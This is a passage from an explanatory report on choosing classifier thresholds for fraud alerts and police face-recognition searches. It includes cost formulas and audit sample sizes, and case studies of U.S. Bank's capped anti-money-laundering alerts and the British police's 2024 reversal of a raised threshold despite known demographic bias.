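The bank can get the same answer by looking only at the payments that one threshold would block and the other would allow. There are 2,082 payments between A and B, and 300 of them (14.4%) are fraudulent. With a ratio of 10, the bank should block payments that are at least 9.1% likely to be fraud, so it should block these as a group, but with a ratio of 5 the minimum rises to 16.7% and it should allow them.

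A's overall precision of 29% is the wrong figure for this decision because it includes the high-scoring payments that either threshold would catch. The payments just below A could easily be 3% fraudulent, so a manager could be wrong to conclude from the 29% that there is room to lower the threshold further.

### Adding a review band

If the bank can also send a payment to a human reviewer, it has three options for each case. Suppose that a review costs *k*, including any harm to an honest customer who has to wait, and that reviewers never make a mistake. Review is better than leaving the payment alone when *k* is less than $p\,C_{FN}$, and better than blocking it automatically when *k* is less than $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The bank should therefore review payments in the range

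$$\frac{k}{C_{FN}} \le p \le 1-\frac{k}{C_{FP}}$$

When a review costs $6, the bank reviews payments scored between 2% and 80%, leaves those below 2% alone, and automatically blocks those above 80%. If a review cost more than about $27, the lower limit would exceed the upper one and the bank would review no payments.

The bank would save money by using A and B as the edges of its band, even without moving to those ideal limits. At a ratio of 10, blocking automatically at B and reviewing the 2,082 payments between A and B would cost $78,432 in total, compared with $119,400 for A alone.

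Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 10% of the frauds they see and wrongly block 5% of the honest payments, the band shrinks to between about 0.03 and 0.38. Most of the change is at the top, because a reviewer who clears a fraudulent payment costs the bank $300, while an automatic block costs at most $30. An organisation should be careful with this result, since under this calculation poor reviewers always lead to more automation. The result depends on the $30 estimate, which has to cover what happens to an honest customer when nobody looks at the case before the bank acts.

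In many settings, the law or the organisation's policy requires a person to check every flag. Only the lower threshold, $k/C_{FN}$, then needs to be set.

### When staff can review only 1,000 flags

Suppose the bank has a policy of that kind and staff who can check 1,000 flags. Threshold B produces 698 flags, leaving capacity for 302 more. Threshold A produces 2,780. If the bank wants to use A, it has four obvious choices. The figures below assume that reviewers are accurate and that the classifier gives higher scores to cases that are more likely to be fraud.

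| Choice | Flags reviewed | Frauds found | What the choice can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough staff for A | 2,780 | 800 | A weak classifier |
| Raise the threshold until it gives 1,000 flags | 1,000 | At least 540 | A lower value on each missed fraud |
| Keep A and review the 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 | At least 540 | 1,780 flags that nobody opens |
| Keep A and review 1,000 flags at random | 1,000 | About 290 | High-scoring frauds that staff skip by chance |

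On the bank's own figures, hiring is the best choice. Reviewing the other 1,780 flags would find up to 260 more frauds. Each would take about seven reviews to find, at a total cost of $42, and each fraud costs $300. However, the bank may keep paying people to sort through errors that better software would not make, or hire them so fast that they review badly.

Raising the threshold, though easy and seemingly technical, means leaving alone many payments with about a 14% chance of being fraudulent. That makes sense only if a missed fraud costs no more than about $42, but the bank had agreed on a figure of $300.

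If staff rank all the flags in one batch and work down from the top, they select the same 1,000 payments as they would by raising the threshold. Unlike raising the threshold, ranking keeps the unopened flags on file, where an auditor can count them. This makes ranking more transparent if someone reports the backlog, but less transparent if the policy document gives "threshold A" and nobody mentions that staff never reach most of the list. When staff rank a new list each day, the effective threshold rises on busy days and falls on quiet ones.

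Random selection finds about half as many frauds, so few organisations would want to use it for all their reviews. But it leaves fraudsters no safe score above A, and the results show how precision changes with the score. A bank could use 900 of its 1,000 reviews for the highest scores and 100 for a random selection from the rest.

### Why outcomes are missing below the threshold

After the system goes live, the organisation learns the truth mostly about the cases it flags. Card fraud is easier than most problems in this respect because victims report fraud that the bank missed. Money launderers don't report themselves, so the bank is less likely to find out which cases it missed.

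Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court, which is what a risk assessment tool has to predict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the version a threshold creates, in which the decision-maker sees the outcome only if the score reaches the threshold.

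Ordinary statistical corrections don't help much here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results only under certain assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A fixed threshold violates this assumption because cases below it are never observed. At threshold B, the bank knows that it caught 500 frauds and left 99,302 payments alone, but it can't tell from those numbers whether it missed no frauds or several thousand.

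The gap also perpetuates itself if the classifier learns only from cases it has selected, as in Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses the same problem in AI systems where one component decides which actions go ahead. One remedy it proposes is to audit randomly chosen suppressed cases at a known rate.

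The same remedy works for any enforcement threshold. If reviewers examine a random one in every hundred unflagged cases, each violation they find represents about a hundred among all unflagged cases. Complaints and tip-offs can't replace random sampling, because nobody knows what share of missed violations they reveal. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) deals with a similar problem in basketball, where the NBA's reviews of the last two minutes of games reveal only missed fouls that the league considers material.

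An organisation can do the same thing before launch by running the classifier without acting on its scores and having reviewers check a random sample from the whole range of scores. That also shows whether the scores are calibrated.

### How many cases to test

Two kinds of test are useful, and they need very different numbers of cases. The first uses cases just above and just below the threshold. If hardly any of the flagged cases just above it are violations, the threshold is probably too low. If many of the unflagged cases just below it are violations, it is probably too high. The second samples from all the unflagged cases to estimate how many violations the system misses in total.

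A standard formula gives the number of cases to review:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

Here *q* is the share of violations the organisation expects to find, and *m* is the margin of error it will accept at 95% confidence.

Suppose the bank blocks payments automatically at B and is considering lowering the threshold to A. It expects about 14.4% of the payments between A and B to be fraudulent. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, it needs to review about 190 of them. It would expect to find 27 frauds, which would put the true share between about 9% and 19%. The low end of that range is barely above the 9.1% required by a cost ratio of 10, so a sample that happened to contain fewer frauds could leave the bank unsure whether to move. Reviewing about 340 payments would give it roughly an 80% chance of a clear answer.

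Estimating total misses takes far more work because violations are rare among unflagged cases. At threshold B, about 0.5% of unflagged payments are fraudulent, and measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 reviews. A sample of 1,000 would typically contain five frauds, a result consistent with about 160 to 1,160 missed frauds in total and a recall of 30% to 76%.

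Small samples with no violations are especially easy to misread. When reviewers find none in *n* cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If a bank checks 300 unflagged payments and finds no fraud, about 1% of all its unflagged payments, or 990, could still be fraudulent.

The bank can save effort by sampling more heavily near the threshold and weighting the results. Suppose it reviews 300 of the 2,082 payments between A and B, and 1,000 of the 97,220 below A. It would expect to find about 43 frauds in the first group, each representing about seven, and two in the second, each representing about 97. The estimate would be about 490 missed frauds, close to the true 500. The second group is the least reliable part of the estimate, because finding one more or one fewer fraud there would change the total by almost 100.

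Reviewers should not know which side of the threshold a case fell on, because they may look less carefully at cases they know the system passed. The organisation should also check error rates separately for each affected group, which can require a larger sample.

### Signing it off

The person who signs off the threshold needs to see its expected effects in numbers that a non-specialist can challenge. For threshold B, the statement could read: "In every 100,000 payments we expect to miss about 500 frauds and wrongly block about 200 honest customers. We accept this because we consider one missed fraud as bad as five wrongful blocks." The statement should also include the model version, the margins of error from the tests and the number of flags staff will leave unopened.

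Someone who does not run the system should check the tests. The team that chose the threshold has an interest in finding that it works, and so do senior managers who would have to pay for more reviewers.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-threshold tests for years and stopped because of the results. The main accounts are the 2018 *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, and the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank's parent company accepted the *Statement of Facts* as true.

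In 2004 the bank started using a monitoring system called SearchSpace, part of which scored each transaction every month for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set its first cap by having this part produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than an alert for every transaction above a certain level of risk. The bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. The usual justification was that investigators would find more by working on "queries", which were rules that looked for particular suspicious patterns. That would have been a reasonable use of scarce staff if the bank had not also capped the six queries, out of 22, that produced the most alerts.

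For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It still had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets were over $340 billion. The bank acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that staffing levels increasingly determined the limits on alerts.

From at least 2007, the bank had investigators review a sample of alerts just below the limits for several queries. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such alerts (36%, misstated in the memo as 26%) had led to a suspicious activity report, the form that banks must file when they suspect a crime. The anti-money-laundering officer warned that a regulator could easily argue for more investigations, and asked for a meeting about staffing but got no answer. A second memo followed in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

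The results had not improved by November 2011, when staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN. The U.S. Attorney's Office gives a range of 30% to 80% across the four queries tested. A suspicious activity report records only a suspicion, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of the transactions were criminal. But by the formula for the lower edge of a review band, leaving such alerts uninvestigated makes sense only if one investigation costs at least half as much as missing a suspicious transaction, a ratio that a bank would probably struggle to defend in public.

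Members of the committee that adjusted the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found in testing would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This was based on an analysis of a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed.

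A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring system. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds, but set them to reproduce the old limit of 500. The system still produced between 380 and 610 alerts a month. Anyone who looked only at the settings would have seen an ordinary threshold. The caps on queries remained until 2014.

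Besides capping alerts, the bank had its system ignore new ones on an account for 90 days if a query had already produced one, however suspicious the activity. In June 2013 wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff. The officials hid the caps from the OCC. The OCC had also recommended an independent check of SearchSpace as early as 2008. In 2013, the employee who managed the system was still writing the validation himself and asking a colleague to sign it, while assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

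In about 2014 an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that queries had selected but that fell below the limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The bank then reviewed several six-month periods of old transactions, which generated more than 24,000 new alerts and led it to file 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports, worth over $318 million, to alert suppression. The rest came from other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by non-customers.

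Only about one in eleven of the look-back alerts led to a report, a much lower share than in the earlier tests. The look-back covered a wider range of failures and probably reached further below the limits, where suspicious activity is rarer. A high rate just below a threshold is good evidence for lowering it, but it can't be multiplied by the number of unflagged cases to estimate how many were missed.

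FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in February 2018. The bank could settle the fine by paying $70 million to the Treasury if its parent company paid $528 million under an agreement with prosecutors to defer criminal charges. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told LaFontaine that the caps, which lasted at least five years, made the system inadequate, and staff memos had described a team "stretched dangerously thin".

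### When a capacity limit is legitimate

Every organisation has a limited number of reviewers, and ignoring that limit can also do harm. If the hypothetical bank gave all 2,780 of A's flags to staff with time for 1,000, they would have about a third of the usual time for each one. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, says that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" allows banks to consider staffing along with other factors.

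A capacity limit seems legitimate if the organisation first works out which threshold its cost ratio calls for, and someone with power over the budget then accepts a different one. The bank's managers might say that the ratio points to A, that they will pay for only 1,000 reviews, and that they expect to miss up to 260 more frauds as a result. Others can then challenge that decision. The managers should also keep testing cases below the threshold and set a date to reconsider the budget. A temporary limit during a surge in cases is easier to justify than one that lasts for years.

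If staffing alone determines the number of flags and nobody says how many violations the organisation will miss, the limit has replaced the decision about risk. U.S. Bank's quota fell by two-thirds while the bank grew, when a judgment about risk would normally have raised it. The bank then stopped the tests, and so lost the evidence that could have forced it to make a proper decision.

It also matters who keeps the money saved by reviewing fewer flags. A police force with a fixed budget has to take officers from other work to review more flags, so limiting reviews may serve the public. A bank that hires fewer investigators keeps the savings, while victims bear most of the harm from the crimes it misses. The bank's view that more staff would not be worth the cost therefore deserves less trust.

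Bankers can fairly object that counting missed reports exaggerates the harm, because some reports are of little use to the police. US regulators have moved some way towards that view. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would let banks shift resources away from lower-risk customers without being criticised for that alone, if they base the decision on a sound risk assessment. According to DLA Piper's *Treasury proposes fundamental reform of financial institutions' AML/CFT program requirements* (2026), once a bank has properly established a programme, FinCEN would also generally take enforcement action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The changes were still proposals when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) appeared in late October.

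Such a rule would probably protect a bank that reviews fewer alerts on low-risk accounts and can show why, but probably not one that behaved as U.S. Bank did. U.S. Bank kept its caps for years while its own tests repeatedly found suspicious activity just below them.

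## British police face searches: a threshold raised and then lowered

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million photographs taken at police stations and held in the Police National Database. The search software returns the closest faces that score above a threshold. In September 2024 police leaders learned from a laboratory test that these searches returned the wrong people far more often for some groups than for others. They raised the threshold, then lowered it again a month later.

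Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, bought the software. It provides the database together with the National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief constables coordinate policy. Officers in each force run the searches and deal with the consequences, so at least three bodies had a plausible claim to set the threshold.

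### Error rates by group

The National Physical Laboratory also compared the error rates of the software, made by Cognitec, between demographic groups. It searched for 401 people aged 12 to 76, using formal portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The collection held roughly 30,000 custody photographs from each of six groups: Asian, black and white people of each sex.

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the collection returned a wrong person 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. This false positive rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men.

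| Person in the picture | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Age made a difference too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

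Press reports often mention that false positives were almost 100 times as common for black women as for white women. That ratio is very imprecise. The rate for white women was 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1%, as would be expected if all the false matches came from a single white woman. False matches for one more white woman could have halved the ratio. The gap is still clear, because the rate for black women was 9.9%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

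A false match does not directly affect the unknown person in the picture. It affects a stranger whose custody photograph the software returns, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, the results were:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of strangers returned as the top match |
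|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men are still the largest group of strangers because police would search for them so often. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

The real database is also much larger than the test collection, and presumably less balanced. If its 19 million photographs match the arrest figures in race and sex, about 190,000 show black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million show white men, more than 400 times as many. A larger database produces more false matches, so at a given threshold the real false-match rates are probably higher than the laboratory's for everyone. The gap between groups could be wider or narrower.

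### Why a higher threshold narrows the gap

When the person being searched for isn't in the collection, the search produces a false match if any face scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, this happened in 38.5% of searches for black women and 1.6% of searches for white men. At 0.90, no wrong face in the test scored above the threshold, so the rate was zero for every group.

The ratio between groups' error rates can grow while the gap between them shrinks. At a threshold of 0.70, nearly three-quarters of searches of black women's faces returned a stranger, about five times the rate for white women. At 0.80, a tenth did, almost 100 times the rate for white women. Black women are much better off at 0.80, but someone who compared the thresholds by the ratio alone would choose 0.70.

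The higher threshold of 0.90 removed the inequality in false positives but produced one in false negatives, because the extra misses were not spread equally across ethnic groups. At that setting the software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of black subjects, including 83% of black men. A missed match usually helps the suspect and harms the victim, although police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people.

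On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. If police ran 1,000 searches for black women who are in the collection and 1,000 for black women who are not, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would prevent 87 false positives and add 14 misses. In the same number of searches for white men, it would prevent no false positives and add 18 misses. A force that mostly searches for white men would therefore notice mainly the extra misses, even if the higher threshold were the right policy for the country as a whole.

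The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between groups at a threshold of 0.85, but the test included only 60 black women and could easily have missed a small difference.

### The order and its reversal

Most of what the public knows about the 2024 decisions comes from internal police documents that Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. After police chiefs learned of the test results in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The council reversed its order the following month.

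The Home Office had some warning of these results. It had updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches but also more false positives for women than for men. It did not publish the laboratory's report until 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on a new law for police face recognition.

The council said it restored the old threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm", according to the news site DESIblitz. It also reissued training and guidance to the people who run the searches. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at any match, and that police must seek other evidence before acting on it.

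A low threshold is reasonable if an operator can discard a wrong face in seconds and a missed match leaves a rapist free, because one false negative may then be as bad as a great many false positives. But the wrong faces that pass the threshold are the closest lookalikes among 19 million photographs, so an operator may find them hard to discard. The training also relies on individual officers to make up for a bias that their leaders had decided to keep.

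The council's documents recorded that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That excludes an unknown number of people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), whose members hold police forces to account locally, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". The wrongful arrest linked to this kind of search came in January 2026. Futurescot's *Ministers urged to introduce primary legislation governing live facial recognition technology* places it in Southampton.

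Other critics objected to the reversal itself. The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The answer depends on how many of the leads lost at the higher threshold were useful.

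### What the fall from 56% to 14% shows

The 56% figure is the share of searches that returned a possible match, right or wrong. If it applied to all 25,000 monthly searches, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more of them with no result. Police lost up to three-quarters of their correct identifications if most of those results were right, but few if most were wrong. In the second case, the higher threshold also spared operators from reviewing many false matches and kept many unrelated people from being wrongly flagged.

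The laboratory's error rates suggest that most matches at the lower threshold were wrong. In its test, searches at a threshold of 0.90 still found 92% of the people who were in the collection. If real searches worked that well, and the council's higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, then the right person was in the database in at most about 15% of searches, because only 14% still returned anyone. Of every 56 searches that returned a match at the lower threshold, at least about 41 would have returned only strangers.

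Real searches probably work less well than the laboratory tests because the pictures are often worse, so the higher threshold may have removed many good leads too. The 56% figure is also hard to interpret. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Police Scotland got a potential match from only 2% of its 4,006 searches in 2023–24. Poor images may explain much of the difference, but the forces may also have been counting different things. For example, one may have counted every result from the software and the other only those that an operator accepted.

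The council, unlike its critics, could have checked how often the lost matches were correct by following up a random sample of searches that returned someone at the lower threshold but nobody at the higher one. About 400 searches would have been enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. Police were running enough searches to collect the sample in a day or two, though confirming who was in each picture would have taken longer. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe give the drop in possible matches but not how many were correct. On the public evidence, neither the council nor its critics can show that they were right about the higher threshold.

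Police could also have replaced the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that they were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias, but it has an interest in saying so. Idemia's near-perfect results on the same photographs are better evidence that police didn't have to choose between bias and missed suspects, at least with good pictures.

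The Home Office bought a new algorithm and in December 2025 expected to start using it in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could adopt it "from next year". Police will therefore have used the old software for more than two years after their leaders learned about the bias.

### The undisclosed setting

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results apply to real searches.

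The Home Office said that at the "operational setting", the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the collection. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at settings of about 0.80 or lower, so the operational setting was probably in that range. If it was 0.75, the figure for black women would be 38.5%, not the widely quoted 9.9%. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

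The risk of helping criminals avoid detection seems a weak reason for police to keep the threshold secret, since a suspect caught on a doorbell camera can't do much with the knowledge that it is 0.80. If police did have a good reason for secrecy, they could still give the threshold and its error rates to a regulator in confidence.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO then asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance*. The police and crime commissioners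 complained that police had not told the affected communities or leading figures in the sector about the bias.

The council was able to raise the threshold, but complaints from the system's users, who felt the loss of leads directly, persuaded it to reverse the change. The people in the database did not know that anyone was making a decision about them. The ICO could have spoken for them if it had known.

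### Published thresholds for live cameras

Police are more open about live face recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives the thresholds of three forces. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, up from an earlier minimum of 0.6. South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and lowers it only if an application gives "a full rationale". Essex Police has used 55 since August 2024 and explains its choice on its website.

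The figure of 0.64 comes from the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 study of NEC's software. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, the study found no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above and eight at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62, using a watchlist of 178,000 images, about ten times the size of Wood Green's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told MPs that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

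Essex's threshold of 55 is on Corsight's scale and London's 0.64 is on NEC's, so the two can't be compared. If NEC squared all its scores, a threshold of 0.41 would flag the same people as 0.64 does now. The public can compare forces only if each one publishes, alongside its threshold, error rates measured on similar images with a watchlist of similar length.

Publishing a threshold may not settle whether a system is biased. Essex Police commissioned two independent studies of its system, which reached different conclusions. It then paused its cameras while it worked with Corsight on the software and on its own procedures.

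### No national limit on errors

Each force can cite a threshold and a test, but the government has never set a limit on errors. In January 2026 an MP asked the Home Office whether it had set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live face recognition. The minister, Sarah Jones, replied that it had not in a written answer of 4 February, *Police* (Jones, 2026). She referred instead to national police guidance, to data protection, equality and human rights law, and to the officers who decide what to do about each alert.

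The laboratory's report on Cognitec's software does not set a limit either. It treats a system as equitable if there is no difference between groups, or if the difference is statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. These criteria are sensible for comparing groups, but a system that wrongly matched a third of people in every group would meet them.

In 2026, the High Court considered a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the force's cameras misidentified as his brother in February 2024, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. They accepted that the technology could be lawful in principle, but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use it. The judges disagreed, as The Record's *UK court determines police use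 of live facial recognition legal* reports. The policy limits the cameras to crime hotspots, protective security operations and places where intelligence suggests a suspect may appear. It also sets detailed rules for watchlists and requires senior officers to oversee deployments.

The ruling settles little about thresholds, though police leaders called it an important victory. The claimants challenged where and on whom police could use the system, not the score at which it sends an alert. On discrimination, the judges said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge" and could not find the policy unlawful on "thin submissions". A claimant with the laboratory's figures for the Police National Database might make a stronger case, since those searches use different software and a secret threshold.

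A higher threshold might not have helped Thompson. When the laboratory tested Cognitec's software, a pair of identical twins scored as high against each other as two photographs of the same person usually do. Thompson and his brother may not look that similar, but raising the threshold can't entirely prevent false matches between close relatives.

### What the planned law would change

The government now intends to replace the current mixture of laws with a single framework in its Police Reform Bill. The ICO had pressed for clearer rules. In its February 2026 response to the consultation, it asked for stricter tests of proportionality and stronger safeguards against bias (MLex, *UK police facial-recognition use needs tighter rules, privacy watchdog says*, 2026). In August it urged police forces to follow its recommendations on managing face recognition data (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to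 Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026).

The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, as well as an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), explains more about who would do what:

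- The government would write a legal code of practice for police, in consultation with the new watchdog.
- The watchdog would advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers.
- If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology.
- Police technologies would have to undergo rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

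The announcement does not mention thresholds or require the watchdog to approve them before police use or change them. If the code set a maximum error rate or a minimum threshold, ministers would have the final say and the watchdog would only advise. Forces would presumably still choose their own thresholds within that limit.

The requirement to test for bias will also mean little unless the code specifies which threshold the test must cover. Cognitec's software showed no significant difference in false positives at 0.85 but a large one at 0.80, so a force could pass the test at 0.85 and then run its searches at 0.80.

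The government said in its response that systems should be properly evaluated and continually reviewed, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). A code could turn that into a duty to re-examine the threshold after a software change or a worrying test result.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said it leaves several things undecided. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will determine "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications", and how national technical and operational standards will emerge. Until the government answers those questions, it is unclear who will decide how many false matches are acceptable. Webster also asks whether the watchdog will have enough money,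 since checking a force's threshold requires people who can run and interpret tests.

He also asks which safeguards will be in the act and which in the code. A limit on error rates would fit better in the code, because ministers can usually update a code faster than Parliament can amend an act. But they can also relax the limit faster, and in 2024 the police council gave way to forces' complaints within about a month. The act could sensibly require a published limit on errors and independent approval of any change that exceeds it, and leave the numbers to the code.

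Parliament may still fill some of these gaps. The bill had not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology and noted concerns about bias in face recognition. The Home Office has separately asked the police inspectorate to examine searches of the Police National Database.

The plan as announced might not have prevented the 2024 reversal. The software had already undergone an independent test, and the police council knew the results when it restored the old threshold. The watchdog could have gone to court only if a force had broken a rule, so the code would have needed a rule on thresholds or error rates that the council's decision violated.

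## Keeping a threshold fixed or revising it

British police chiefs raised their face-search threshold in autumn 2024 and lowered it again a month later. A rule against changing thresholds would have prevented the reduction, but also the increase. Organisations need some way to revise a threshold that turns out to be wrong without reconsidering it whenever somebody complains.

### The case for leaving it alone

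Under a fixed threshold, the same behavior gets the same result over time. If a bank lowers its threshold in March, it will block payments in April that it would have allowed in February, though the customers did nothing different. Keeping the threshold fixed also means that managers know how many flags to expect and reviewers learn what a borderline case looks like.

Restricting changes to a threshold also makes it harder for managers to change it for bad reasons. A rule against changes might have stopped U.S. Bank from cutting its alert quota while the bank was growing. A fixed threshold also keeps statistics comparable from year to year. If a police force raises its threshold and gets fewer alerts, readers of its annual figures may wrongly conclude that there are fewer wanted people on the street.

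The argument about statistics is the weakest, because an organisation can store its scores and keep reporting how many cases would have passed the old threshold. The argument about pressure is stronger, but a rule against changes would also have kept U.S. Bank's quota in place once it was too low.

Keeping a threshold fixed treats the same conduct alike, while revising it as the fraud rate changes treats the same risk alike. Suppose fraud falls by half, and a customer makes exactly the kind of payment that the bank blocked last year. The conduct is the same, but the payment is now about half as likely to be fraudulent. If fraud rises instead, people who think an innocent customer shouldn't face more blocks merely because strangers are committing more fraud will want to keep the threshold fixed. Their view is more persuasive where being flagged is itself harmful, as with a stop in the street.

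### What changes over time

The case for revision starts with drift. When violations become rarer, threshold A loses its advantage over B. These are the costs at a ratio of 10:

| Violations per 100,000 cases | Cost of A, in false positives | Cost of B, in false positives | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,980 | 5,198 | A |
| 500 | 2,990 | 2,699 | B |

The two thresholds cost the same when about 0.6% of cases are violations. Once the base rate has fallen to 0.5%, keeping A costs about 11% more than switching to B. That is a moderate loss, much smaller than the 31% extra cost of using B instead of A when the base rate is 1%.

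Costs change too. If the bank starts recovering half the money from each missed fraud, its cost ratio falls from 10 to 5, and B becomes the better threshold even at the old base rate. The bank can't make this adjustment by improving the scores, because the change is in how much a missed fraud costs.

Offenders also adapt to enforcement, which is harder to deal with because it can look like a fall in crime.

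### Refitting the scores instead

The switch from A to B seems to contradict the cost formula, in which the threshold depends only on the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 10, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.091, whatever the base rate.

The formula applies to calibrated scores, and the fall in fraud has put the bank's scores out of calibration, so the same score now corresponds to a lower risk. When 1% of all payments are fraudulent, 14.4% of those scoring between A and B are fraudulent, and the bank should block them. When the base rate halves, this group contains 150 frauds among 1,941 payments, or 7.7%, and the bank should let them through.

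If only the proportion of violations has changed, Elkan's correction for unrepresentative training samples works here too. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply it to medical tests used in places where a disease is more or less common. With *p* for the old probability, *b* for the old base rate, and primes for the new values:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

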